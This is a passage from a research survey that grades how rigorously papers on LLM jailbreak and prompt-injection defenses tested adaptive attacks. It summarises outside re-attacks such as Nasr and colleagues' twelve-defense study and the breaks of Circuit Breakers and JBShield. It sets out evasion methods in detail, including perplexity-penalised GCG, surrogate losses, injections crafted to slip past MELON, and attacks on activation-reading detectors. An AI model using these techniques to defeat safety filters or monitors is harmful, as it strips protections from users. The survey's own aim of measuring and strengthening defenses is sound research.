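−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) < T

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The team set the threshold T at the highest value found among the harmful requests in AdvBench. No bare request can therefore trip the filter, and it reacts only to what an attacker adds. A stricter version applies the same test to every stretch of ten tokens, so that a fluent request can't make up for a garbled suffix.

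The easier test used ordinary GCG suffixes, which worked on 79% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 96% of requests to Guanaco-7B. The basic filter caught every suffix on four of the five models and 99% on the fifth, and the stricter version caught every suffix on all five.

The team then considered an attacker who knows the filter and responds by "adding a perplexity term to their objective". That passage puts the paper at level 3. The new loss was

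L = (1 − α) · L(agreement) + α · L(perplexity)

where α sets how much the search cares about fluent wording. At α = 0.1, nearly all suffixes got past the basic filter, but only about 20% got past the stricter one. With larger values of α the attack stopped working, because the search couldn't find text that was both fluent and effective. The team also tried shorter suffixes, which contain less improbable text.

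| Suffix length (α = 0.1) | Obtains an answer | Passes the stricter filter | Both, if the two are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |

An attacker needs a suffix that both passes and works, but the paper gives only the separate rates, so the last column shows their product. For ten tokens, the true rate could be as high as 32% if the suffixes that pass tend to be the ones that work, or close to zero if they tend to be the ones that fail.

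The paper concludes that the filter works even against an attacker who has its weights, at least with the search methods of 2023. That conclusion is fair for the stricter version, but the basic version let through nearly all of the penalized suffixes, and about a third of those still got an answer. Some of these successes needed no attack, since Guanaco answered 31% of harmful requests without a suffix. The stricter filter also blocked about 9% of ordinary prompts, and the team considers it untenable to lose one harmless query in ten.

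The same paper tests two defenses that alter the prompt. In the first, ChatGPT paraphrases each prompt before the model sees it, which cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. The team then proposed a two-stage attack that finds a prompt that breaks the model, then finds an input that makes the paraphraser write out that prompt. They showed this was possible by getting a paraphraser to reproduce a ten-token string exactly, but they gave only this one demonstration, so there is no success rate. The main text names the paraphraser as Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the appendix names it as Vicuna-7B.

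The second defense splits words into unusual tokens, which reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. The team adapted the attack by using a suffix of single characters separated by spaces. It succeeded 11% of the time, no better than the requests with no suffix. As with JBShield, the adapted attack was less successful than the original, so the original's 52% is the figure to use when judging the defense.

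The 513,000 model evaluations are not enough for level 4. The team spread them over two models and took the figure from the original GCG work, so it is far below ten times the default. The tailored attacks also all rely on the same gradient search.

Unusually, the team had no stake in whether the defenses worked. They describe their goal as testing representative defenses, not developing new ones. The inclusion rule requires a proposed defense, so a strict coder could exclude the paper, which would leave the sample with one Western level 3 test instead of two.

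The team also doubts that defenders should have to withstand attackers who know everything, and calls this "only an aspirational goal". Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. Mo and colleagues at Peking University took a similar position when they kept their defensive prefix secret, so this view appears in both Chinese and Western papers.

### A stand-in for SmoothLLM

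SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes a percentage q of the characters in each, and returns an answer from the majority. If s is the chance that a single garbled copy gets a safe answer, the chance that the defense holds is

Σ C(N, t) · sᵗ · (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

With ten copies and an 80% chance that garbling stops the attack in each one (s = 0.8), the defense holds 99.4% of the time. If an attacker finds a prompt that survives garbling 70% of the time (s = 0.3), the defense holds only 15% of the time, so it depends on such prompts being hard to find.

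Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee from this formula by assuming that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of its characters change. They observed roughly this behavior in GCG's suffixes, but an attacker need not use suffixes with that weakness. The certificate column should therefore include the assumption along with the guarantee.

In the main evaluation, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both. These figures slightly favor the defense, because the team tried many combinations of N and q and plotted the best. PAIR did much better than GCG against the defense. On a standard set of 100 requests, its success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

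For the adaptive test, Robey and colleagues first proved that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly, because random garbling and a majority vote have no usable gradient. The proof is no evidence of safety, since the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke also lacked usable gradients. Robey and colleagues then looked for a stand-in that behaves like SmoothLLM but has gradients.

Their first idea was to average GCG's loss over the garbled copies. This failed for a technical reason: changing characters also changes how many tokens the text splits into, so the gradients from different copies have different sizes and can't be added. Their second idea was to garble tokens instead of characters, which keeps the length constant. The search then minimizes

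(1/N) Σ L(request + Zⱼ)

where each Zⱼ is a randomly garbled copy of the suffix. The team used GCG to find suffixes that work on this stand-in and sent them to the real SmoothLLM. They did no better than suffixes optimized for an undefended model.

The test is clearly level 3, because averaging over garbled copies would be pointless against a defense that doesn't garble anything. It is still fairly weak, because the stand-in garbles only the suffix, while SmoothLLM can change any character in the prompt. A suffix that works against the stand-in may therefore fail against SmoothLLM. GCG could also have attacked SmoothLLM without a stand-in. It needs gradients only to shortlist candidates, so it could have computed the gradients on the clean prompt and then scored the candidates on copies garbled as SmoothLLM would.

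A larger problem is that Robey and colleagues adapted GCG, which their defense already stopped almost completely, but did not adapt PAIR. PAIR prompts from a stored collection still succeeded on 47% of requests to Vicuna, so the best attacker would succeed at least that often, regardless of how the adapted GCG performed. A PAIR search that could use SmoothLLM's replies might have succeeded more often.

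For GCG, the team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. When prompts were heavily garbled, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and counting those replies as jailbreaks made the defense look worse than it was. For PAIR, the team used Llama Guard, which tends to miss real jailbreaks and so makes the defense look better.

### A guarantee against added tokens

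Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added a suffix of d tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request. So for a request P and any such suffix a,

Pr(erase-and-check flags P + a) ≥ Pr(filter flags P)

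Kumar and colleagues could calculate the guarantee without running an attack, by measuring how often the filter detects harmful requests with no suffix attached. Llama 2 detected 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests, and a small classifier trained for the job detected all 120 held-out requests. With Llama 2 and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts.

This guarantee holds against any attacker, however well informed, who only adds a short suffix to the request, but not against PAIR, which rewrites the request. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows very quickly. Guarding against six tokens inserted anywhere took 28 seconds per prompt.

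Because the guaranteed method is slow, they also propose three faster versions without a guarantee, and these are the ones they attacked. They changed GCG's objective so that it searches for suffixes that make the classifier label a harmful prompt as safe. Against the classifier alone, 20-token suffixes worked every time. The version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts still caught over 90% of attacks, and the one that repeatedly deletes the token that most hinders detection caught over 94%. The third, which uses gradients to choose deletions, caught 76%.

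Level 1 seems the better reading, though coders could reasonably disagree. The team ran the search without the erasing step, which is the part that Kumar and colleagues invented, and the altered GCG objective would suit any text classifier. However, the team altered GCG to some extent, and the classifier is part of the defense, which suggests level 3.

Leaving out that step matters because detection could fall to about 30% if an attacker found a suffix that kept working after any partial cut. With a 20-token suffix, only one of the 20 shortened versions is the bare request, so a random 30% of them includes it 30% of the time. A detection rate above 90% must therefore come mostly from versions that still have part of the suffix, which means that GCG's suffixes stop working when they lose a few tokens. GCG optimized each suffix only at full length, so it did not select for suffixes that survive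 cuts. A tailored test would have measured whether such suffixes exist.

### Two optimized defensive prompts

RPO closely resembles Mo and colleagues' Prompt Adversarial Tuning, and Zhou and colleagues describe the two methods as concurrent. Each team used a gradient search and 25 harmful requests to find a short string that makes a model refuse even under attack. RPO's string is 20 tokens long and follows the user's message. During training, the search regularly produces new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current string, adds handwritten jailbreaks, and improves the string against whichever attack is working best. Mo and colleagues trained only against GCG.

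Both papers also reach level 2 in the same way. Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who "can optimize an attack on top of the RPO suffix" and ran unmodified GCG and PAIR with the suffix in place.

| Attack | Vicuna: no defense | Ordinary test | Defense known | Llama-2-7B: no defense | Ordinary test | Defense known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82% | 16% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 58% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
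| Handwritten jailbreaks | 79% | 70% | Not reported | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Knowing the defense barely helped attackers here, but it raised GCG's success on Vicuna from 1% to 23% in the Peking University paper. The results for PAIR are almost the same, at 20% and 21%. RPO may be the stronger defense against GCG, but the teams used different versions of Vicuna and different judges. GCG also succeeded on fewer undefended requests in this test, 58% compared with 92%.

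The table's last row matters more than the adaptive test. It shows that handwritten jailbreaks from a public collection worked on 70% of requests to Vicuna with RPO in place. Zhou and colleagues define their attacker as one who can "freely select various jailbreaks until the attack is successful". Such an attacker would succeed on at least 70% of requests to Vicuna, and the 20% is the result for just one weaker attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little safety training for the suffix to build on, and Xie and colleagues suggested something similar for Self-Reminder.

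The abstract instead gives success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2. Llama-2 started at 4% or less for every attack, so there was almost nothing to reduce. On GPT-4, PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 6%. But on HarmBench, a larger set of requests that includes copyright violations and other behavior missing from RPO's training, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The unfamiliar requests probably explain the smaller drop, since the suffix was trained against PAIR and the attack itself was not new.

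Zhou and colleagues tested one rival defense harder than their own. Against the perplexity filter, they used the Maryland team's penalized GCG, a level 3 attack, which raised attack success on Vicuna from 1% to 14%. They kept the generic attacks for SmoothLLM and rephrasing because they considered those defenses difficult to adapt to, so the results for both are identical in the ordinary and adaptive comparisons. RPO has the lowest attack success rates against PAIR in the adaptive comparison, but the defenses faced different standards of attack.

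### Circuit Breakers and published attacks

Zou, Phan and colleagues relied entirely on existing kinds of attack, but they gave the attacker much more access than the other teams did. Their method retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the ones it used to have. The training combines two losses:

L(harmful text) = max(0, cos(old activations, new activations))

L(ordinary text) = distance between old and new activations

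The first loss reaches zero when the old and new activations point in unrelated directions, and the second preserves the model's ordinary behavior. Training starts with most of the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts it to the second. The idea is that a model has to represent harmful content to write it, whatever the prompt, so the defense doesn't need to recognize any particular attack.

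Zou, Phan and colleagues tested nine attacks. Six use ordinary text, among them GCG, PAIR and translation into other languages. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The input search replaces the words of the prompt with arbitrary numbers that correspond to no text, which gives it far more freedom than GCG. The last attack adds directions associated with refusal to the model's activations, or subtracts them. Ordinary chatbot users could not carry out the last two attacks. The comparison model in the table below had been trained specifically against GCG.

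| Attack | Mistral-7B: original | Trained against GCG | Circuit Breakers | Llama-3-8B: original | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input search | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Changed activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

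The variety of attacks is the best feature of this evaluation. Someone who ran only GCG would have preferred the model trained against GCG, which PAIR still broke 60% of the time. The average success rate over the nine attacks and the unattacked requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. But an attacker can choose the strongest attack, which on Mistral was PAIR at 23.3%, and also trying other attacks on each request would succeed at least that often.

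None of the attacks exploits the way Circuit Breakers works. The attack that changes the model's activations comes closest, but it targets the model's tendency to refuse, and Circuit Breakers is meant to work even when the model fails to refuse. That puts the paper at level 2. This rating is provisional because the detailed attack settings are in an appendix, and if any of them was changed for this defense, the paper would move to level 3.

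Besides its main method, the paper tested a probe, a small classifier that monitors the model's activations and stops the answer if it detects harm. On Mistral, the better of two probes reduced average attack success over five conditions from 80.6% to 14.3%, nearly matching the main method's 11.2%. This was a weaker test, and the paper states more plainly than most defense papers that the attacker knew nothing about the probe and "does not directly optimize against it".

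The original evaluation of circuit breakers was unreliable, even though it gave attackers high access and included a long list of attacks. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% attack success with a few simple changes to the input search. The codebook therefore correctly records access separately from the level.

### An open case in SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding starts from the observation that refusals such as "I cannot" remain among a model's likelier openings even when a jailbreak succeeds. Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained a second, safer copy of the model on refusals of 36 harmful requests. When the defended model begins an answer, each possible next token x gets the score

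p(x) + a · (p′(x) − p(x))

where p and p′ are the probabilities from the original and the safer model, and a sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 80% and "I" 5%, while the safer model gives them 5% and 90%. With a = 0.5, the scores become 42.5% and 47.5%, so the refusal moves ahead.

SafeDecoding tests its defense against six published attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on five open models. The defense steers only the first few tokens of each answer, to save time and keep answers useful. An attacker who knew this would look for answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. If the paper tested an attack like that, it belongs at level 3. Otherwise, it belongs at level 1 or 2, depending on whether the attack searches ran with the steering in place, which has not been coded yet.

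### Human testers and Constitutional Classifiers

None of the countable teams, including the one at Gray Swan AI, recruited people to attack its defense, but Anthropic did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters around a language model and, according to its subtitle, reports results from "Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming", in which people try to break the system on the developer's behalf.

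The subtitle also specifies universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. These are harder for an attacker to achieve than the individual successes counted in an ordinary attack success rate. A filter could stop every universal jailbreak and still fail against someone who writes a new prompt for each request, so the two kinds of result should be listed separately.

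The grading is also stricter. A language model checks each answer against a list of topics that a full answer should cover, and the answer has to address a minimum number of them. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the answer offers concrete steps. For the same answers, this grader would probably give a lower attack success rate than the Maryland team's list of refusal phrases.

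Human testing earns level 4 only if it also meets level 3, which requires that the testers had some knowledge of the filters and used it. People who see only refusals and revise their prompts in response are doing what PAIR does, with more skill, so a coder who applied the codebook literally would assign level 2. That would be a strange result for thousands of hours of work, and it suggests that the codebook should treat a large human effort as a separate case. To code the paper properly, a coder needs to know how many testers there were, what Anthropic told them, what counted as winning, and how many won.

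Anthropic's newer system adds probes that read the model's activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit human testers supported by HackerOne, a company that organizes outside searches for security flaws. They also thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research group FAR.AI for attacking the system. Two of the paper's contributors also attacked the classifiers. A four-person university team like the one behind SmoothLLM could hardly arrange testing on this scale.

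The outside organizations tested "various versions" of the system. Attacks that helped shape a defense don't count as an adaptive test of it, as with Prompt Adversarial Tuning, so a coder would need separate results for the finished version.

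## What happened when outsiders attacked published defenses

Researchers who attack their own defense know it better than anyone, but they have little reason to keep trying after an attack fails, because a successful attack would force them to redesign the defense before publishing. They also tend to test for weaknesses they already thought of while building it. In a re-attack study, other researchers attack a published defense and compare their success rate with the one originally reported. They usually have the opposite bias, because their paper is better if they break the defense.

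Outsiders' tests can give very different results from the original team's, even when that team took adaptive attacks seriously. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for prompt injections by alternately searching for injections that evade it and retraining it to catch them. They reported that it missed almost no injections, including those adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues then got past it in every case they tried. One of their injections presented the attacker's task as the main one and the assigned task as a step toward it.

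### Twelve defenses in one study

Nasr and colleagues published the largest re-attack study in October 2025. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. They attacked 12 defenses and report success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense, so no defense faced all four families of attack.

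Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested as jailbreak defenses, both on requests from HarmBench.

| Jailbreak defense | Reinforcement learning | Gradient search (GCG) |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | 98% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | Not run |

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a prompt, receives the defended model's answer and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. The team ran 32 sessions for each request and used the scores to update the attacking model's weights. They also gave the attacking model the method section of the paper that proposed the defense, which makes this a level 3 attack.

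The GCG result for RPO is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues had already run GCG with their defense in place and reported 1% success on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2. Nasr and colleagues also followed the published version of GCG but succeeded 96% of the time. Both tests are level 2, so knowledge of the defense can't explain the gap. The requests differed, and the models, judges or search settings may have too. The result is also less surprising given how often handwritten jailbreaks beat RPO in the original paper.

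The other ten defenses target prompt injection. The team attacked seven of them with a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts after reading their results. The search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle email, travel bookings and similar tasks.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search |
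|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The "above 90%" success rate in the abstract depends partly on the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the search didn't reach 90% against any of the seven defenses, but it succeeded only 75% of the time even with no defense. Spotlighting and PIGuard lowered that 75% noticeably. PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

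The remaining three defenses did no better. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, which also relies on training, and it beat Data Sentinel as described above.

The online competition for human testers offered $20,000 in prizes and was also limited to prompt injection. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automatic search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favors the humans because it sets everyone who tried a scenario against a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Participants didn't know that a defense might be present, so even this large effort would be level 2 under the codebook. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give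 human testers the details of the defense.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached similar conclusions a few months earlier in a smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They adapted GCG and a related search to eight defenses and succeeded more than half the time against each. For paraphrasing, they used the two-stage attack that the Maryland team had proposed but demonstrated only once. However, they compared their optimized attacks with plain injections, which succeeded only 9% of the time against one of their two agents even without a defense. Part of the increase therefore comes from optimizing the attack at all, and the study doesn't separate this from the effect of tailoring the attack to the defense.

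### What knowledge of the defense added

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare comparison of the same attack with and without knowledge of the defense. The defense relies on the observation that a hijacked agent follows the instructions injected through outside material and largely ignores the user's request. It therefore runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. If both runs make similar tool calls, such as sending the same email, the defense attributes the call to the outside material and stops the agent.

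On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed attack beat MELON 23% of the time, and the automatic search beat it 76% of the time with no information about how MELON works. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search the MELON paper and code, the rate rose to 95%. The attacking model soon began writing injections that took effect only in the normal run, so the second run had no matching call.

Searching against the defended system added 53 percentage points to the attack's success rate, and knowledge of the design added another 19. The search had already succeeded in 76% of cases, so knowledge could add at most 24 points, and it removed about four fifths of the remaining failures. Its smaller gain therefore doesn't show that knowledge matters less. The comparison also covers only one defense on one model, and the team reports that separate runs of the search vary a lot.

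The 76% supports the loose threshold, since a good search at level 2 was enough to show that MELON was weak. An ordinary level 2 test might not have been enough, because this search used a strong model that received detailed feedback, while most defense papers that reach level 2 run something closer to 100 steps of GCG.

### Circuit Breakers and access to the input numbers

Schwinn and Simon Geisler, at the Technical University of Munich, had re-attacked Circuit Breakers earlier, in the same year as the original paper. They doubted the low success rates the paper reported for the input search (15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B), because in other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change the input numbers freely normally succeed every time.

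Schwinn and Geisler replaced the attack's optimization method, which had been very sensitive to its step size. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, because the models tended to keep writing x's after a successful opening. These two changes raised success to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. Finally, they collected 20 answers per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%.

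Nearly half the final rate therefore came from counting the best of 20 answers. This fairly models an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it differs from the original measure. Only the new starting text was a response to the defended models' behavior, so a strict coder might call the whole attack level 2. The attack worked equally well on three models without the defense.

The main reason for caution is how much access the attack assumes. Schwinn and Geisler call their threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary systems, though it is realistic for models that anyone can download. By itself, this study shows that the original test was poor, but it doesn't show that ordinary users could get past Circuit Breakers. The later reinforcement learning attack is stronger evidence of that, because it used ordinary text and also reached 100%.

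### JBShield's zero

JBShield is the only Chinese-led defense in the worked sample that outsiders are known to have attacked. The JBShield paper had tested the defense with an adaptive attack that changed the objectives of three automatic searches, and reported that none succeeded on Llama-3-8B. In May 2026, Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar of Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts published *Revisiting JBShield*, which attacks the defense on the same model. They could not rerun the original adaptive attack because the JBShield paper doesn't describe the attack's formula in detail and no code for it was available.

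An attacker can escape JBShield's detector by lowering either the toxic score or the jailbreak score. Derya and Sunar tried several objectives on 100 HarmBench requests. They calculated success rates over the requests for which the search produced a candidate suffix. The last column below gives the rates recalculated over all 100.

| What the search targeted | Published success rate | Successes per 100 requests |
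|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 6.1% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score | 0% | 0 |
| Both scores, equally weighted | 14.2% | 14 |
| Toxic score | 50.0% | 47 |
| Toxic score and tendency to refuse | 53.4% | 47 |

Lowering the jailbreak score was easy, but the resulting prompts never got a harmful answer. Trying to lower the jailbreak and toxic scores together worked poorly, because changes that reduced one tended to raise the other. The attack in the original JBShield test was meant to lower the toxic score and raise the jailbreak score, which was at least half right. Its failure therefore probably had more to do with how the team weighted or ran the search, but it is impossible to tell without the formula.

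The final version, called JB-GCG, drops GCG's usual goal of making the model begin with a phrase of agreement. It minimizes

L(x) = −cos(h(x), r) + s_t(x)²

where h(x) is the model's activation for the prompt, s_t is JBShield's toxic score, and r is a direction that separates harmless prompts from ones the model would refuse. In the paper's plots, harmless prompts have positive values along r, so the first term moves the activation toward their side. Derya and Sunar present the combination as an improvement on targeting the toxic score alone. Counted over all requests, though, the two did equally well.

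Across five configurations, JB-GCG's published success rate against JBShield's detector averages 46.2%, or 43% of all requests. Against the full system, which also alters the model's activations, the highest rate in those configurations is 30.7%, or 27 of 100 requests. Derya and Sunar say the two halves of this mitigation work separately, so a high jailbreak score can still trigger one of them after a prompt escapes detection. That would explain the lower rate. The attack still worked when they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, reaching 64.1% against the detector and 38.0% against the full system in one case.

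These rates are not directly comparable with the original zeros, because the requests and the judge differ. But a different judge is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to a quarter or more of all requests. The attack also took little compute, averaging about 40 search steps per prompt, compared with 500 in the standard version of GCG.

### Two new defenses and their authors' attacks on them

Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the activations along the direction r at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how far this profile f lies from the average profile μ of harmless prompts:

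d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together, so an unusual combination counts as distant even if each number is ordinary. RTV also measures each prompt's distance from plain harmful requests, which the model can be expected to refuse by itself, and flags any prompt that is far from both groups. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts.

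The adaptive test of RTV assumed an attacker who knows everything about the defense. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as JB-GCG had needed against JBShield. According to the RTV paper, the attacker's two goals, stopping the model from refusing and making the prompt look harmless, conflict with each other.

The 7% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack took 13 times as many steps as JB-GCG, but JB-GCG takes only 40, and 520 steps is about the length of an ordinary GCG search. Most searches used nearly all of their 600 allowed steps, so a longer search might have done better. RTV also caught only 58% of a set of PAIR prompts, but the adaptive attacks were all based on GCG. As with SmoothLLM, the adaptive tests used an attack that the defense already handled fairly well instead of the more promising one.

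There may also be a mistake in the attack itself. The term that is supposed to make a prompt look harmless is

λ / (d² + ε)

where λ is a weight and ε is a tiny constant. The search minimizes its loss, and this term gets smaller as d grows. As printed, it would therefore push prompts away from the harmless group and make them easier to detect. This could be a misprint. However, when Derya and Sunar tried five values of λ on 20 prompts, the smallest worked best, which is what one would expect if the term was hurting the attack.

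A month later, a group led from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan also broke other teams' defenses and proposed its own. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four detectors that read a model's internal signals. Their loss has the same form as the one in the Maryland team's attack on the perplexity filter, but replaces the perplexity term with a different evasion term for each detector. For HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a direction linked to refusal, the term penalized similarity to that direction. For HSF, a small classifier, it rewarded a "harmless" classification.

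| Detector | Undetected jailbreaks, Llama-2-7B | Undetected jailbreaks, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 50% | 81% |
| MTK, the group's own | 17% | 13% |

The four older detectors average 60% on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna under level 3 attacks by a Chinese-led team. The team applied the same general method to its own defense, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). MTK records the known prompts that a new prompt most resembles at each layer and flags unusual sequences.

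MTK's low figures should be read with the same caution as RTV's. MTK relies on rankings, which have no usable gradient, so the team had to attack an approximation of it, and a better approximation may exist. The team also chose the weight on the evasion term to maximize all jailbreaks, including those the detector caught. A different weight might have produced more undetected ones. In both papers the new defense did far better than the old ones, but its inventors designed the attacks on it, so neither result counts as a re-attack by outsiders.

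### Attackers with unlimited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. One could reasonably object that few real attackers have it. A company can also limit how many messages a user sends and close accounts that keep triggering its filters. On this view, a defense that stops the first hundred attempts is useful even if it fails eventually.

The human competition partly supports this. Depending on the model, between 0% and 2.4% of the submissions against MELON succeeded, so a typical participant would have needed dozens of tries or more. A service that closed accounts after ten failures would have stopped most participants. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this point when they call detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

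But when the automatic search succeeded against a defended system, it often needed few queries. The median ranged from 13 to 110, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians leave out the scenarios in which it never succeeded, so they understate the average effort. Even so, anyone can send 13 queries, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

The objection applies more strongly to the jailbreak results. The reinforcement learning attack on RPO and Circuit Breakers allowed 160 attempts per request (five in each of 32 sessions) and trained a proprietary model that had no safety training. Few criminals could repeat that today. The attack is still a fair test of a paper that claims robustness, but its success rates of 98% and 100% are poor estimates of how often ordinary users would succeed.

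A single success rate can also understate the risk. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the usual figure as the attacker's best case under one choice of settings. In its experiments with PAIR and another attack, the best single setting failed on requests that other settings broke, so an attacker who can switch settings would succeed on more requests than the published rate. The most informative result would be a curve showing the share of requests broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, since readers could then choose the number of attempts they consider realistic.

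### Which defenses outsiders choose to attack

None of the 12 defenses in the largest study is known to be Chinese-led, so the study can't be used to compare how well Chinese and Western defenses hold up. At least seven are led from American universities or companies: RPO (University of Illinois), Circuit Breakers (Gray Swan AI), Data Sentinel (Pennsylvania State University), MELON (University of California, Santa Barbara), PromptGuard (Meta), Model Armor (Google) and Protect AI's detector. The other five remain unclassified. Many more of the broken defenses are Western, but only because outsiders attacked more Western defenses.

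Nasr and colleagues mention two papers from the Chinese and Hong Kong part of the worked sample, but they did not attack either paper's defense. They cite Self-Reminder as an example of testing on fixed prompts, and both Self-Reminder and the Peking University paper on example refusals as cases where researchers ran generic attacks. Their list of weak tests also includes work from Meta and xAI.

The team chose its 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques. It left out defenses that make an agent commit to a plan before reading any outside material, because the attack was guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. This was arguably reasonable, since such defenses suit only some tasks, but the result, like that for the thirteen broken image defenses, doesn't show how many defenses fail in general. Familiarity may also have mattered, since two of the lead researchers had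 worked on defenses in the set, Chawin Sitawarin on StruQ and Sander Schulhoff on Prompt Sandwiching. The attackers therefore weren't entirely outsiders to those two defenses.

Outsiders also prefer defenses that are easy to run. Schwinn and Geisler, who showed that the Circuit Breakers defense was weak, thank its team for helping with the evaluation and for releasing code and trained models, which greatly reduced their work. A team that releases nothing is much less likely to see its defense broken in public. Well-known defenses get attacked repeatedly. The Protect AI detector and the trick of repeating the user's request after outside material appear both in the 12 and in the eight that Zhan and colleagues attacked.

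Counting broken defenses could distort a comparison between countries if outsiders attack one group's defenses more often. Suppose there are 50 Chinese-led and 50 Western-led defenses, and a competent attacker could break 90% of each group. If outsiders attack 10 of the Chinese-led defenses and 30 of the Western-led ones, they will break about 9 and 27. The failure rates would then appear to be 18% and 54%, although the two groups are equally weak. Dividing by the number attacked would fix this only if outsiders chose their targets at random and published their failed attacks. Researchers rarely write a paper about a defense they couldn't break, so the published record probably leaves out many failed attempts.

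For most defenses in the worked sample, the lack of a known re-attack is therefore almost no evidence of how strong they are. Goal prioritization and the two Peking University defenses may be stronger than RPO, or nobody may have seriously tried to break them.

Automation could reduce this problem by making it less work to re-attack defenses. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write and test new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. The agents developed their best algorithm on unrelated models, yet it succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. With tools like this, one team could attack every defense on a list instead of picking a dozen. However, the attacks need the model's weights, so they still couldn't test defenses that companies keep private.

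## Counting the papers and comparing the two groups

Four Chinese-led and four Western-led papers in the worked sample have a level, and the two groups' levels are almost the same. Every paper ran at least a generic search with the defense in place, and two papers in each group tailored an attack to the defense. The groups differ only because JBShield, the detector from Wuhan University, is the one paper at level 4.

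| Threshold | Chinese-led | Western-led | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
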